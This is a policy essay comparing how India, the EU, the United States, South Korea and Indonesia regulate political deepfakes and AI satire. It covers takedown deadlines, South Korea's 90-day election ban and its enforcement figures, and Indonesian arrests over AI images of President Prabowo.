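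Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to act on a removal order from a court or government agency. According to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026), this limit applies to unlawful content in general, so it also covers ordinary cartoons and text posts. For nonconsensual nudity and doctored sexual images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two.

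An agency has to give reasons for its notice. A platform that ignores the notice can lose its safe harbour, which is its immunity from liability for users' posts. The rules set no matching penalty for an agency that sends a bad notice. A user who complains to the platform may wait up to seven days for an answer, although the platform had only three hours to delete the post.

### The chief minister who never danced

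In September 2026 an Instagram account called AI Kavala posted a video of V. D. Satheesan, the chief minister of Kerala, dancing to a film song with employees of the state electricity board. Kerala had a power shortage, and people were criticising the government's restrictions. The account attached an AI disclaimer and called the video entertainment. It passed five million views within hours, and later reports put the total above ten million, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026).

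Satheesan was amused, and told a seminar that he had danced better than the film star Mohanlal and the actor Vijay, who became chief minister of neighbouring Tamil Nadu. He then asked how the law should treat what AI creates.

Open Magazine says the video was not automatically illegal. It made a political point and did not appear to ask anyone for money or invent an endorsement. But it has little protection under the 2026 rules. Satheesan's face and movements looked convincing, so the video probably counts as synthetically generated information. It also falsely depicted a person. Its maker needed a label prominent enough to satisfy Instagram, and anyone who reposted it without the disclaimer could have broken the rules.

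If Satheesan had been offended, a government agency could have sent Instagram a removal notice. Instagram would have had three hours to decide whether to keep up a joke about electricity and risk losing its immunity in one of its largest markets. Most of the audience might have seen the video by then, but a less popular satirist would have lost the clip before it found viewers. The joke survived because its target laughed, and a law should not make satire depend on the target's reaction.

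Particle's *Bombay HC Sets Deadlines in Kamra Challenge to SAHYOG Portal, IT Rules* reports that lawyers for the comedian Kunal Kamra told a court that police had asked for the removal of a satirical post about a chief minister's trip to Davos. This claim comes only from his lawyers, and the government had not yet filed a reply.

### The challenges to India's powers

Much of the dispute concerns Sahyog, a home ministry portal that central agencies and state governments use to send removal notices. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) says the portal operates with little transparency and even fewer safeguards. The Wire's *Supreme Court Stays HC Proceedings Challenging Legality of Sahyog Portal* (2026) cites more than 2,300 blocking orders to 19 platforms between October 2024 and October 2025. X's own total for half a year is far higher, but the two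 figures are not comparable because X may have counted individual posts or requests that came by other routes.

Another section of India's IT Act, 69A, already lets the government block content, with safeguards such as prior notice and a chance to be heard. Kamra's main objection is that officials can use the portal to avoid those safeguards, according to Outlook India's *Kunal Kamra Moves Bombay High Court Against Sahyog Portal*. He also argued that even an ordinary policeman could order the removal of whatever he found objectionable, Benwal (2026) reports in *Ordinary Policemen Directing Content Take Down*.

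X lost the first major case in September 2025, when a judge of the Karnataka High Court upheld the portal and ruled that X, as an American company, could not rely on Article 19 of the constitution, which gives citizens freedom of speech. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls the reasoning weak, because the constitution's equality guarantee does protect foreign companies. The ruling can also leave users' speech undefended, because the company that receives a removal order cannot argue free speech and the citizen who could may never see the order.

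X appealed, and Kamra and a senior lawyer, Haresh Jagtiani, brought their own cases in Bombay. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted these proceedings and a related appeal while it considered a government request that it hear them all. The government argued that the high courts had contradicted each other, because the Bombay High Court had struck down another part of the IT Rules. That part barred users from posting information about the central government that a government fact-checking unit had marked as false.

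The Tech Trace's *Edition 34* is right that the contradiction between the Bombay and Karnataka cases is overstated, since the first concerned what people may post and the second concerned how officials get posts removed. The government's rule about information on itself is closer to seditious libel, though it leads to deletion instead of prison.

The Supreme Court's order stopped the lawsuits, so officials can keep sending removal notices that nobody can challenge in those cases. On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned the two petitions without setting a new date (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). X was also asking the Gujarat High Court to change a direction requiring it to join the portal (LiveLaw, 2026, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*).

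### The EU's slower procedure

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, sets no fixed deadline for removing content. Anyone can notify a platform of content they consider illegal. They must explain why they think it is illegal, give its exact location and state their good-faith belief that the notice is accurate. The platform must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". It can lose its immunity from liability if it fails to act promptly on a notice that makes the illegality obvious without detailed legal study.

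A satirist has much better protection here than in India or the United States. The platform must give reasons for removing a post. Except on the smallest platforms, the satirist then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint. After that, the satirist can go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop processing notices from people who often send plainly unfounded ones. Governments must state the legal basis and reasons for their orders, and platforms must publish how many orders they receive.

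| | United States | India | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a removal | The person depicted or their representative | A court or government agency; users by complaint | Anyone by notice; national authorities by order |
| What they must show | Good-faith belief that publication lacked consent | Reasons why the content is unlawful | An explanation of why the content is illegal |
| Deadline | 48 hours | 3 hours for orders; 2 hours for intimate images | None fixed |
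| The maker's remedy | None in the Act | Complaint to the platform, up to 7 days | Reasons, free complaint, dispute body, court |
| False notices | No penalty | No specific penalty | Suspension for repeated abuse |

Appeals under the EU procedure can't protect satire that is illegal under national law, because "illegal content" means whatever EU or national law forbids. If a member state still punishes insults to its president, a caricature of the president is illegal content there, and a careful moderator who follows every step will remove it. If Denmark's proposed right against imitations became law, imitations that violate it would also count as illegal content.

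Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU also have to assess and reduce risks to society, including some from lawful disinformation. Enarsson finds these duties vague about how much content platforms should restrict. The volume of posts forces them to use automated detection, which handles irony badly, so she expects them both to delete satire and to miss forgeries presented as satire. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, but regulators can penalise poor procedures as well as failures to remove content, so the incentives favour deletion less heavily than in India.

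### Why California's platform law fell

AB 2655, the companion to California's ban on distributing election deepfakes, relied on users to report such clips to large platforms close to an election. X and the video platform Rumble joined Kohls and The Babylon Bee in challenging the law, and Judge John Mendez ruled for them on 5 August 2025. According to Spoto, the state argued that the deepfakes were unprotected lies that caused "specific tangible harms".

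That argument didn't address the objection on which the court decided the case. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, forbids treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides state laws that conflict with it. By requiring platforms to take down users' videos, AB 2655 would have made them legally responsible for those videos, as a newspaper is for what it prints. Even a perfect definition of a deceptive deepfake would not have saved the law, because the problem was that it regulated platforms.

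The challengers also argued that AB 2655 violated platforms' right to moderate as they choose, an argument the Ninth Circuit may address in California's pending appeal. The state had agreed not to enforce the law during the case, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

Congress can narrow Section 230, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not say whether it does. The Congressional Research Service expects that a platform facing FTC action might claim immunity, and that the FTC would reply that the newer law implicitly overrides Section 230 for this purpose. American states can regulate the person who makes or knowingly publishes a deepfake, but a removal duty for platforms needs federal law.

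### Safeguards, and what they cost victims

Victims have a strong case for speed. The albums that prosecutors attribute to Cornelius Shannon drew millions of views, and no later judgment can make viewers forget them. Sexual images should therefore be removed before any dispute over them is heard, because wrongly removing one does the public little harm, while wrongly leaving one up keeps harming someone for as long as it stays online. For a clip about how an official governs, wrongful removal is the greater risk. The five safeguards below should therefore apply with different force to the two kinds of material.

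Letting only the depicted person complain would stop a ministry or a party's supporters from reporting every joke about its leader. But a friend who finds a forged nude would have to reach the victim first, and the victim may be a child or too distressed to act. The US rule allowing authorised representatives to complain is a sensible answer, and police should be able to act for children. False voting instructions may depict nobody, so an independent electoral body needs its own right to complain.

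**Removal should require a court order when the clip shows an official acting in public.** The test should depend on the scene, whatever the person's job. A judge would have to approve the removal of a fake that showed a minister taking decisions, giving a speech or dancing during a power cut. Removing a forged nude of the same minister, or an advertisement that used the minister's face to sell a bogus investment, would not need a judge's approval. Under this rule, Senator Jon Ossoff would have had to persuade a judge that viewers would believe the beauty treatments were real.

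This safeguard has the most serious drawback, because a convincing fake of a candidate taking a bribe could stay up through the last night of a campaign. A duty judge who rules within 24 hours would reduce the damage, and the platform could attach a notice that the candidate disputes the clip. False reports that a candidate has withdrawn, like the one about Catherine Connolly, should go straight to the electoral body, which can check them in minutes.

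**Notice to the maker.** People cannot contest a removal they don't know about. In political cases the notice should come before the platform acts, so that the maker can reply to the judge, but in sexual cases it should come afterwards. Even then it can endanger the victim, because an abuser who knows that only the depicted person can complain will realize that she did. The notice should leave out her contact details, and police should be able to delay it.

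Platforms should quickly restore lawful political clips that they have removed. Under US copyright law, a platform restores material 10 to 14 business days after the uploader disputes its removal, a wait that could outlast the final two weeks of a campaign. A deadline of one or two days would be better, unless the complainant goes to court. Sexual images should stay down until a person has reviewed the dispute, because otherwise an abuser could put them back online with a false denial. Legislators should penalise only knowingly false complaints, because a victim who fears punishment for an honest mistake may not complain.

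Requiring platforms to give reasons for removals and hear appeals, as the EU does, is easier to defend than fining them for deleting satire. Such fines would balance platforms' incentives directly, but in the United States they would probably violate the platforms' own right to choose what they carry.

Publishing counts of government removal requests is a safeguard that does not harm victims, provided that the state publishes totals without names. The Indian figures became public because journalists used a right-to-information request and X went to court. A useful count would list each agency's requests by legal ground, how many the platforms refused, how many posts were later restored, and how many requests concerned criticism of the government or its members. Without the last figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a portal built to fight deepfakes mostly removes fraud or jokes.

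## South Korea's 90-day ban in practice

South Korea has applied a blanket ban on realistic AI campaign material in three nationwide elections: parliamentary in April 2024, presidential in June 2025 and local in June 2026. This is the fullest test of such a ban so far, and Korean officials publish more figures about it than India does about its removal notices.

### The rule

From 90 days before an election until polling day, Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act bans making, editing, sharing, showing or posting AI-generated sounds, images or video for election campaigning if they are "difficult to distinguish from reality". The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about $6,800 to $34,000).

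Before the 90 days begin, people may campaign with deepfakes if they label them. According to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*, the fine for leaving off the label is up to 10 million won, and people who also spread false information face heavier penalties.

Labelling a clip does not exempt it from the ban during the 90 days. The interior minister, Yoon Ho-jung, confirmed this in April 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026). Prosecutors do not have to prove that the clip was false or that its maker meant to deceive anyone, and the depicted person's consent is no defence. The ban in New South Wales has a consent defence and lasts only a few weeks, but unlike Korea's, it also covers clips that are not realistic.

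That requirement ought to protect obvious jokes, but the National Election Commission, which runs elections and polices campaigning, reads it broadly. In April 2025 it told internet companies that voters must be able to recognise a fake intuitively, and that "even a slight possibility of misunderstanding" breaks the law (Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*). The commission's test would prohibit a clip that only a few careless people might believe, which a reasonable-viewer test would allow. Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris would probably be prohibited too.

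The commission also warned ordinary voters that month, because anyone could now easily make AI images. In its examples, reported by the Korean legal newspaper 한국법률일보, a voter commits an offence by making an AI image of a favourite candidate and posting it with a message of support. A voter also commits an offence by using an AI image to draw attention to an issue about a candidate and adding that the candidate should lose.

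### From a label to a ban

For the 2022 presidential election, the People Power Party created an AI avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, which gave cheeky answers to questions from the public in a series of videos. It was popular with voters in their twenties and thirties. In January 2022 the commission responded to such methods with guidelines that allowed candidates to campaign with deepfakes if they labelled them and the content was neither false nor defamatory, as 한국법률일보 reported at the time. South Korea later rejected a similar rule.

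Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) describes how opinion changed. In the June 2022 local elections, after Yoon had become president, some of the party's candidates used an avatar of him in fake videos that seemed to show him endorsing them. The commission could do little because the law set no penalty.

A parliamentary committee took up the problem in November 2023. Its members first leaned towards allowing AI material with a label, and discussed how it might cut the cost of campaigns. Jang Dong-hyeok, a member who now leads the People Power Party, objected that fake videos were hard to define in law and that the potential for abuse was extensive. The committee moved to a blanket ban, which parliament passed on 20 December and which took effect on 29 January 2024.

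Jang's argument was a weak reason for a ban, because a ban needs a definition just as much as a labelling rule does. An uncertain definition also does more damage when the penalty is seven years in prison than when it is a fine for a missing label. Lawmakers took the 90 days from a rule that limits the publicity of sitting members of parliament by stopping them from publishing reports on their own work before a general election. That period has nothing to do with how long it takes to correct a fake.

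### Ten thousand posts, 26 suspects

| Vote | Deepfake posts found or reported for deletion | People police investigated | People police referred for prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary, April 2024 | 388 | – | – |
| Presidential, June 2025 | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
| Local, June 2026 | 10,319 by 27 May | 87 | 26 |

The first two post counts come from *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026). The number of posts rose 27-fold in 14 months. Deepfake tools became much better and cheaper in that time, but officials may also have searched harder, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

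The commission formed a 440-member team for the 2026 vote. By 20 May it had asked for the deletion of 8,832 posts. It had also filed two criminal complaints, asked for one investigation and issued 32 warnings, about one formal step for every 250 posts. A week later, deletion requests had reached 10,319, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. That was an increase of more than 200 a day, and at that pace the total would have passed the 2025 figure the next day, with six days of campaigning left.

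Police figures are much smaller. By polling day, officers had caught 51 people in 32 deepfake cases, of which 16 involved video, 15 images and one a voice (Asia Business Daily, *From Deepfakes to Assault*). Final figures published on 4 December show that police investigated 87 people over deepfakes and referred 26 for prosecution (최 2026, *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*). The six-month limit for prosecuting election offences had expired the day before. Deepfake suspects were about 1% of the 8,192 people investigated for all election offences, while 2,546 were investigated for false claims and smears in general.

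One person can publish many posts, so the figures of 26 suspects and more than 10,000 posts are not strictly comparable. Even so, the ban works mainly as a removal system. Its maximum sentence of seven years adds pressure to comply with removal requests, which nearly always end with a deletion and no trial.

Some of the deleted posts were probably dangerous. In the 2026 race for governor of South Gyeongsang Province, police looked into allegations that one campaign had made deepfakes to defame an opponent, and they suspected public officials of taking part (OECD, *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation*, 2026). But the published totals don't separate forgeries from jokes and tributes. People often ask commission staff why they are interfering with posts made "out of fan support". In May an AI image spread that seemed to show Cho Kuk, a party leader standing for parliament, from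 behind as he carried shopping through a market. His campaign denied making it. Such an image could mislead voters slightly in his favour, but the risk of prison for it seems hard to justify.

The commission's officials also admit they struggle to identify material shared in closed group chats on apps such as KakaoTalk. Enforcement therefore falls mostly on public posts, where opponents and journalists can rebut a fake, and much less on private messages, where they can't.

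Most platforms comply with the commission's requests. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reports 251,379 illegal election posts of all kinds over four elections from 2022 to 2025, and 11,105 of them (about 4%) were still online. Foreign platforms such as Facebook and YouTube were the worst for delays and refusals.

A website can challenge a deletion request in court, but the case can take years. In April 2020, two days before a general election, the commission's Daejeon office asked a women's community site to delete three items unrelated to deepfakes. The site's operator sued and lost on appeal. In December 2025, more than five years after the election, the Supreme Court overturned that ruling and sent the case back (대법원's *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025)).

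### A spliced confession

The best-known removal of the 2024 campaign involved a clip that could be made without AI. Its maker rearranged the words of a televised speech that Yoon gave as a candidate in 2022, so that he seemed to confess to running an incompetent and corrupt government. The clip's title called the speech imaginary. In February 2024 police asked the communications standards regulator to have the clip blocked, and the regulator agreed within days.

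The clip was a forgery made by rearranging Yoon's words, but anyone who saw the title could tell it was satire. People who came across a copy without the title might have believed it. The regulator's decision removed the clip for both groups without a court ruling on whether its maker had done anything wrong.

### Three cases called the first

Reports from May 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 each describe the first enforcement of the deepfake rules. The reports are consistent because each case involved a different rule.

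On 29 May 2025, five days before the presidential election, the commission filed the first criminal complaint under the 90-day ban, against three YouTube channel operators. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* says they were accused of posting images of candidates in prison uniforms 35 times and ten videos in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates.

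In December 2025, a local election office in North Gyeongsang Province fined two people 5 million won each for breaking the labelling duty, according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025). These seem to have been the first fines over labels. The 90-day ban had not begun, because the local elections were still more than five months away.

The third case began in February 2026, when a Democratic Party contender for mayor of Nam District in the city of Ulsan posted a video styled as a news report. It falsely claimed that Time magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district, and the newsreader's face and voice were generated by AI. The commission complained to the police on 9 February, and he withdrew two weeks later. This was the first complaint under the provision that increases the penalty for spreading false facts with a deepfake,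 according to a court report by 이 (2026), *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*. Korea JoongAng Daily calls it the first report to police since the deepfake rules began, which overlooks the three YouTubers.

In a ruling reported on 3 December 2026, the Ulsan District Court convicted him and fined him 2 million won, about $1,400. The 90-day ban before the June vote did not start until 5 March, so it played no part in his conviction. He was guilty because he had told voters something false about himself, which is a good reason to convict a candidate. A rule against false claims by candidates could have supported the conviction without a ban on AI.

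His case also shows a gap in narrower laws. A ban on lies about how, when or whether people can vote would not cover a fake endorsement from Time. Nobody could sue for defamation either, because the only person the video described was the man it praised. To cover such a lie, a legislature needs an offence of deceiving voters about a candidate's record or support, with proof that the candidate intended to deceive them.

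The penalties are badly matched to the harm. The Ulsan candidate lied to voters and paid 2 million won. A voter who posts a flattering AI picture during the 90 days faces a statutory minimum fine of 10 million. The harm from the YouTubers' prison pictures falls somewhere between the two. A realistic image of a candidate in a cell could persuade someone that he was jailed, but it is also a common way of saying that he belongs there. The ban doesn't require a court to decide which the maker meant.

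### What a 92% accurate detector would do

The interior ministry and the National Forensic Service developed software to detect deepfakes for the 2026 elections. Ahn reports that it was about 92% accurate in tests, but its usefulness depends on what share of the clips it checks are fake.

Suppose officials run 100,000 clips through the software, 1% are fake, and the software correctly classifies 92% of both real and fake clips.

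| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Real clips | 7,920 | 91,080 | 99,000 |
| Total | 8,840 | 91,160 | 100,000 |

The software flags 920 of the 1,000 fakes and 7,920 (8%) of the 99,000 genuine clips. Only about one in ten of the 8,840 flagged clips is fake.

The software's flags are more accurate if people have already picked out suspicious clips. If half of the 100,000 clips were fake, the software would flag 46,000 fakes and 4,000 real clips, so 92% of its flags would be right. Officials who check only reported posts will therefore do much better than officials who scan a whole platform. But opponents also report genuine recordings that embarrass their candidate, and a false alarm could lead officials to remove true information just before a vote.

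The usual answer is to have a person check each flag, but a commission official told Korea JoongAng Daily that staff depend on the software because they can't tell many of the videos from real footage by eye. The workload would be manageable, with 8,840 flags coming to about 20 for each of the 440 staff. Reviewers would still need other evidence, such as the original recording or an answer from the person shown, and in the last days of a campaign they may not get it in time.

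Even a perfect detector could show only whether AI made a clip, not whether the clip is a joke, whether anyone would believe it or whether it misleads voters. Officials enforcing the Korean ban hardly need to consider those other questions, so detection software gives them much of the evidence they need. It would be only one piece of evidence if the offence were based on deception.

### The challenge in the Constitutional Court

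On 1 October 2025 Open Net Korea, a group that defends free expression online, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban. The group's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) argues that the law punishes people for using a technology, whatever they say with it. The ban covers satire that questions whether a candidate is fit for office, a reconstruction of a proven event for which no footage survives, and a made-up face that a voter uses to campaign anonymously for fear of retaliation.

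Open Net also argues that the ban was unnecessary, because the commission had said beforehand that the existing offence of publishing false facts could cover deceptive deepfakes. The Ulsan conviction supports that argument. Open Net's claim that the ban has no precedent anywhere in the world is weaker. It may have been true in 2025, but New South Wales passed a comparable offence five months later.

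The government argues that the harm goes beyond any one candidate. Kim Min-seok, then prime minister, said in April 2026 that AI could now fabricate scenes and statements, and that this undermined trust in elections themselves. That is a strong argument against convincing forgeries, but it doesn't explain why a clearly labelled clip should be a crime for three months when the same law treats the label as sufficient the day before the ban begins.

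The complaint is still pending, but a recent ruling may help Open Net. On 26 November 2026 the court struck down an old ban on distributing documents meant to influence a vote in the 180 days before it. 장 (2026), in *‘과잉금지 원칙’ 꺼내든 헌재… 정치적 표현의 자유 영역 넓혔다*, reports that the judges relied on the principle against excessive restriction, which is close to the European proportionality test. Parliament had already replaced that rule with a 120-day ban in 2023, so the ruling leaves the newer ban in place. A ban on AI material is also narrower than a ban on documents in general. Still, the court has now rejected one long pre-election ban on political expression, and the deepfake ban carries up to seven years in prison.

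### The law on false and manipulated information

South Korea also has a law that applies all year round, the Network Act, which is its main statute on online information. In July 2026 it began enforcing changes to the act that let courts award damages of up to five times the proven loss against news organisations and large social media channels that spread false or manipulated information for profit or to cause harm. Anyone who distributes information more than twice after a court has confirmed it is false can be fined up to 1 billion won, about $656,000 (Security Management's *South Korea Begins Enforcement of False Information Law*). Platforms with more than a million daily users must handle reports of such content, for example by removing it or suspending accounts, and publish figures every six months.

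JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information* describes the law's test as explained by the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization, the industry's self-regulatory body. The information must be false or manipulated, and the person spreading it must know that and intend to cause harm or gain an unfair benefit. The content must also infringe someone's personal or property rights or the public interest. Opinions, value judgments based on objective facts, satire and parody do not count.

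The test is better than the election ban because it protects people who forward a fake in good faith and explicitly excludes satire. But its other elements do little to protect a satirist who uses AI. The clip of a minister as a pig at a trough could meet all of them, leaving only the satire exclusion to keep it lawful. Platform moderators handling a complaint will be the first to apply that exclusion.

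The governing party says the country needs the law because false stories feed division and hatred. Two recent cases are its best evidence. Unfounded theories about election fraud, many of them on YouTube, helped fuel Yoon's short-lived declaration of martial law in 2024. Fake audio of a dead actress linked her death to the actor Kim Soo-hyun, and the claims led to more than 2,000 articles in a week and badly damaged his career before police could investigate. There is a real argument for multiplying damages in such cases, because ordinary damages may not deter a channel that earns more from a false story than it would pay the victim.

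Critics answer that the definition of false or manipulated information is unclear and that journalists will censor themselves. The Journalists Association of Korea spoke of an "unavoidable chilling effect" if newsrooms repeatedly face huge legal claims. Others point out that private platforms will apply different standards and may be overly cautious with political speech. Prime Minister Han Seong-sook promised to protect legitimate criticism as far as possible, but that promise does not bind platform moderators or politicians who sue.

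The US State Department has objected too. Sarah Rogers, its under secretary for public diplomacy, called the measure a "censorship bill" that threatened technology cooperation between the two countries, according to Biometric Update's *US criticizes allies’ deepfake laws as other countries tighten AI controls*. She also feared that it would encourage similar rules elsewhere. Korean journalists have raised similar concerns about censorship, but Washington also has a commercial interest, since the duties fall on American companies such as Google, which owns YouTube. The United States has its own 48-hour removal duty for intimate images, so it can't be objecting to removal duties in general.

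In July 2026, a panel of the Constitutional Court dismissed a lawyer's complaint against part of the Network Act at the preliminary stage, finding that the complaint did not meet the filing requirements (홍, 2026, *헌재, 가짜뉴스법 헌법소원 각하*). The panel therefore did not consider whether the law restricts speech too much.

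## Arrests over AI images of presidents and ministers

South Korean police enforce an offence that parliament wrote for deepfakes, while Indonesian police have used older, broader laws to arrest people over AI images of leaders. By October 2026, Indonesian police had arrested a student over a satirical AI image of President Prabowo Subianto, a man over an AI video of him, and two more men over posts about one of his speeches. That month, the government's communications agency said that police had arrested nobody for insulting the president in the two years since he took office, according to CNN Indonesia's *Bakom* (2026). That may be correct as a description of the charges, which were indecency, manipulation of electronic information, identity theft, misinformation and incitement.

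Indonesia also has a specific insult law in its new Criminal Code, in force since January 2026. It punishes attacks on the president's honour, but only if the president himself complains. For the other offences, police can act on anyone's report.

### The kissing presidents

In March 2025 an art and design student at the Bandung Institute of Technology posted on X an AI-generated image of Prabowo and his predecessor, Joko Widodo, kissing on the mouth. In VOI's *Prabowo Subianto And Jokowi's Kiss Meme*, political researcher Teuku Harza Mauludi said the image mocked a bargain between two former opponents, in which Widodo gave his support and Prabowo made Widodo's son vice president. Harza compared it to the 1990 painting on the Berlin Wall of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev kissing East Germany's Erich Honecker.

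Nobody in the reported debate argued that the image had fooled people. Widodo said it had gone too far and that democracy has limits, which is a complaint about disrespect.

Someone reported the image to police on 24 March, and the reports don't identify either president as the complainant. Police arrested the student, identified only as SSS, on 6 or 7 May. The six-week wait makes it hard to argue that the image posed an urgent danger to the public. Police used Indonesia's main internet statute, the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law), to bring charges of indecent content and manipulating electronic information. Together the charges carried up to 12 years in prison.

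Police released the student on Sunday 11 May, after four or five days. *Police release ITB student arrested over ‘indecent’ meme* (Uli and Indra, 2025) reports that she and her parents had appealed for her release and her family had apologised to both presidents. The university thanked the president and the national police chief. Habiburokhman, who chairs the parliamentary commission on legal affairs, had offered to be her guarantor (Indonesian National Police's *DPR’s Commission III Chair Seeks Detention Suspension for ITB Student* (2025)). Police said they wanted her to be able to continue her studies, according to VOI's *This Is The Reason The Police Suspended The Detention Of ITB Students*. A student at a less famous university, without a senior politician to vouch for her, might have stayed in custody much longer.

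Her release did not end the case. The Jakarta Post's *Satire is protected speech* (2025) noted that police had not dropped the charges and that the image was still online. Since the state left the image up, the arrest can't have been meant to protect viewers. The editorial expected other people to stop posting political jokes. *The Creator of the Jokowi-Prabowo Meme Must Not Be Criminalized!*, a statement from the Southeast Asian digital rights group SAFEnet, objected that suspending her detention was the wrong remedy because she remained a suspect.

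Hasan Nasbi, head of communications at the president's office, told the state news agency ANTARA that she was young and deserved counselling, and that officials should answer criticism with guidance instead of punishment. But he added that any breach of the law was a matter for the police.

The two charges went wrong in different ways, and a drafter can learn from both.

The term "indecency" allowed police to punish someone for breaking a taboo. The image contained no nudity, so it would fall outside an offence limited to intimate images, such as the American one. Harza thought that many Indonesians were not used to seeing two men kiss, so they saw an attack on the men's sexuality and missed the criticism. CNN Indonesia's *Rights groups criticise student's arrest over Jokowi-Prabowo kissing meme* (2025) describes the charge as one of violating public morality. A law against sexual deepfakes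 that uses terms like these will also cover images that are merely offensive.

The manipulation charge is more worrying because the law behind it looks carefully worded. Farizal Pranata Bahri, a lawyer who supported the charge, told VOI that the article covers changing a person's image so that it seems authentic. That is close to requiring deception, and it should have protected her. But Farizal said that authenticity includes making a photo into a meme or caricature that resembles the original. On his reading, every digital caricature with a recognisable face is a forgery. He also argued that the head of state is a symbol whose honour the law must protect, which is the reasoning of an insult law.

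The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled against Turkey in *Şorli*, a case about a very similar joke, but it has no jurisdiction over Indonesia.

### Fakes that took people's money

About two months before the student posted her image, the same police force used the ITE Law against deepfakes that did real harm. On 16 January 2025, officers in Central Lampung arrested a 29-year-old, AMA, over videos in which Prabowo and his vice president seemed to promote government aid programmes (Indonesian National Police's *INP Arrests Suspect Behind Deepfake Scams Impersonating Officials* (2025)). According to a legal column by Abidin, hundreds of people in 20 provinces fell for the scheme and lost tens of millions of rupiah in total.

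In February police arrested a second suspect, JS, aged 25, who had used deepfakes of Prabowo and the finance minister, Sri Mulyani. JS took Rp65 million (about $4,000) from roughly 100 people who thought they were applying for poverty relief, an average of about $40 each. Police handed both suspects to prosecutors in April, according to OECD's *Legal Action Taken Over Deepfake Fraud Impersonating President and Officials* (2025). Abidin adds that, in a third case that month, East Java police caught three people who had made a deepfake of the province's governor, Khofifah.

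These arrests were justified because the suspects intended the videos to deceive people, and the victims believed them and paid money. The suspects used ministers' faces only because people trust ministers, and the offence would be the same if the videos had shown a television doctor.

JS downloaded videos that other people had uploaded rather than making them, according to Polda Kepri's *Deep Fake Scammers with Profit of IDR 65 Million Arrested*. A fraud offence that punishes only the person who creates a deepfake would not have applied to JS.

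Raidi (2025), in *Police Arrest Suspect in Deepfake Scam Using Video of President Prabowo*, reports that police charged JS under Article 51(1) of the ITE Law. They also used this article against the student. The maximum penalty is the same for someone who defrauded about 100 poor families and someone who made a satirical political image, because neither money nor a deceived victim is part of the offence.

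### One week in August

On 31 July 2026, President Prabowo said that Iran had nuclear weapons. On 3 August, somebody posted on Threads that the Iranian embassy had denied it, and jokingly invited the embassy to get in touch if it needed coordinates, implying that Iran might want to bomb the palace. Some replies were nastier. One proposed waiting for the motorcade until "his head" appeared. Another suggested sparing the palace because it belonged to the people, and supplying the president's home addresses instead, since one shot would be enough.

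The next day a member of the public, identified as FSS, complained to the West Java police that the post threatened national unity. Within three days police had arrested two men: AYP, 49, in Jakarta for editing and spreading the post, and AF, 40, in Central Java for commenting on it (Wicaksono, 2026, *Polisi Tetapkan Dua Tersangka Terkait Unggahan Prabowo–Iran di Threads*).

This case is useful because it involved no deepfake. Police again used the ITE Law's article on manipulated information, this time against text, alongside its provisions on threats and four articles of the Criminal Code (Amnesty International Indonesia's *Release citizens arrested for social media posts on Prabowo's Iran statement* (2026)). Lai (2026), in *Arrests over posts on Prabowo’s Iran remark raise free speech alarm*, says police relied on provisions about provocation and incitement. Sources also disagree on the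 maximum sentence the men faced. Amnesty gives it as four years and Hivos' *Suppression of criticism of government continues with arrest of two netizens* gives it as two, although the manipulation article alone had exposed the fraud suspects to 12.

Amnesty's director, Usman Hamid, went too far in arguing that verbal anger is no crime unless physical violence accompanies it. A remark about shooting a president as his motorcade passes can be a real threat, and police were entitled to ask who wrote it. The American court in *Watts* would have looked at the tone and the audience before deciding whether the remark was a threat. The original post is much easier to judge, because nobody could seriously think that Iran's embassy needed a Threads post to find the presidential palace.

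Hamid's legal objection is stronger. Indonesia's Constitutional Court had ruled in 2025 that online commotion is not an offence under the ITE Law and that government bodies cannot file defamation complaints. This removed two ways for officials to pursue critics. The West Java police instead accepted a complaint from a private citizen whom the post did not mention, and brought charges of incitement and manipulation.

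In the same week, the same police force announced an arrest that did involve AI, but accounts of it differ. OECD's *AI-Generated Manipulated Video of President Prabowo Leads to Arrest in Cimahi* describes one man from Cimahi, near Bandung, who turned images of Prabowo into a "provocative video with misleading narratives" and was charged with identity theft and spreading misinformation. Liputan6's *Ini Motif Tiga Warga Cimahi Bikin Deepfake AI dan Ancam Prabowo* (2026) describes three Cimahi residents who made a deepfake of Prabowo and posted threats against him on Threads to make an account more popular.

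The most likely explanation is that police presented the AI video and the Threads posts together, and that Liputan6 counted the video suspect with the two Threads suspects. Amnesty also placed those two in Cimahi, which would fit a mix-up between the cases.

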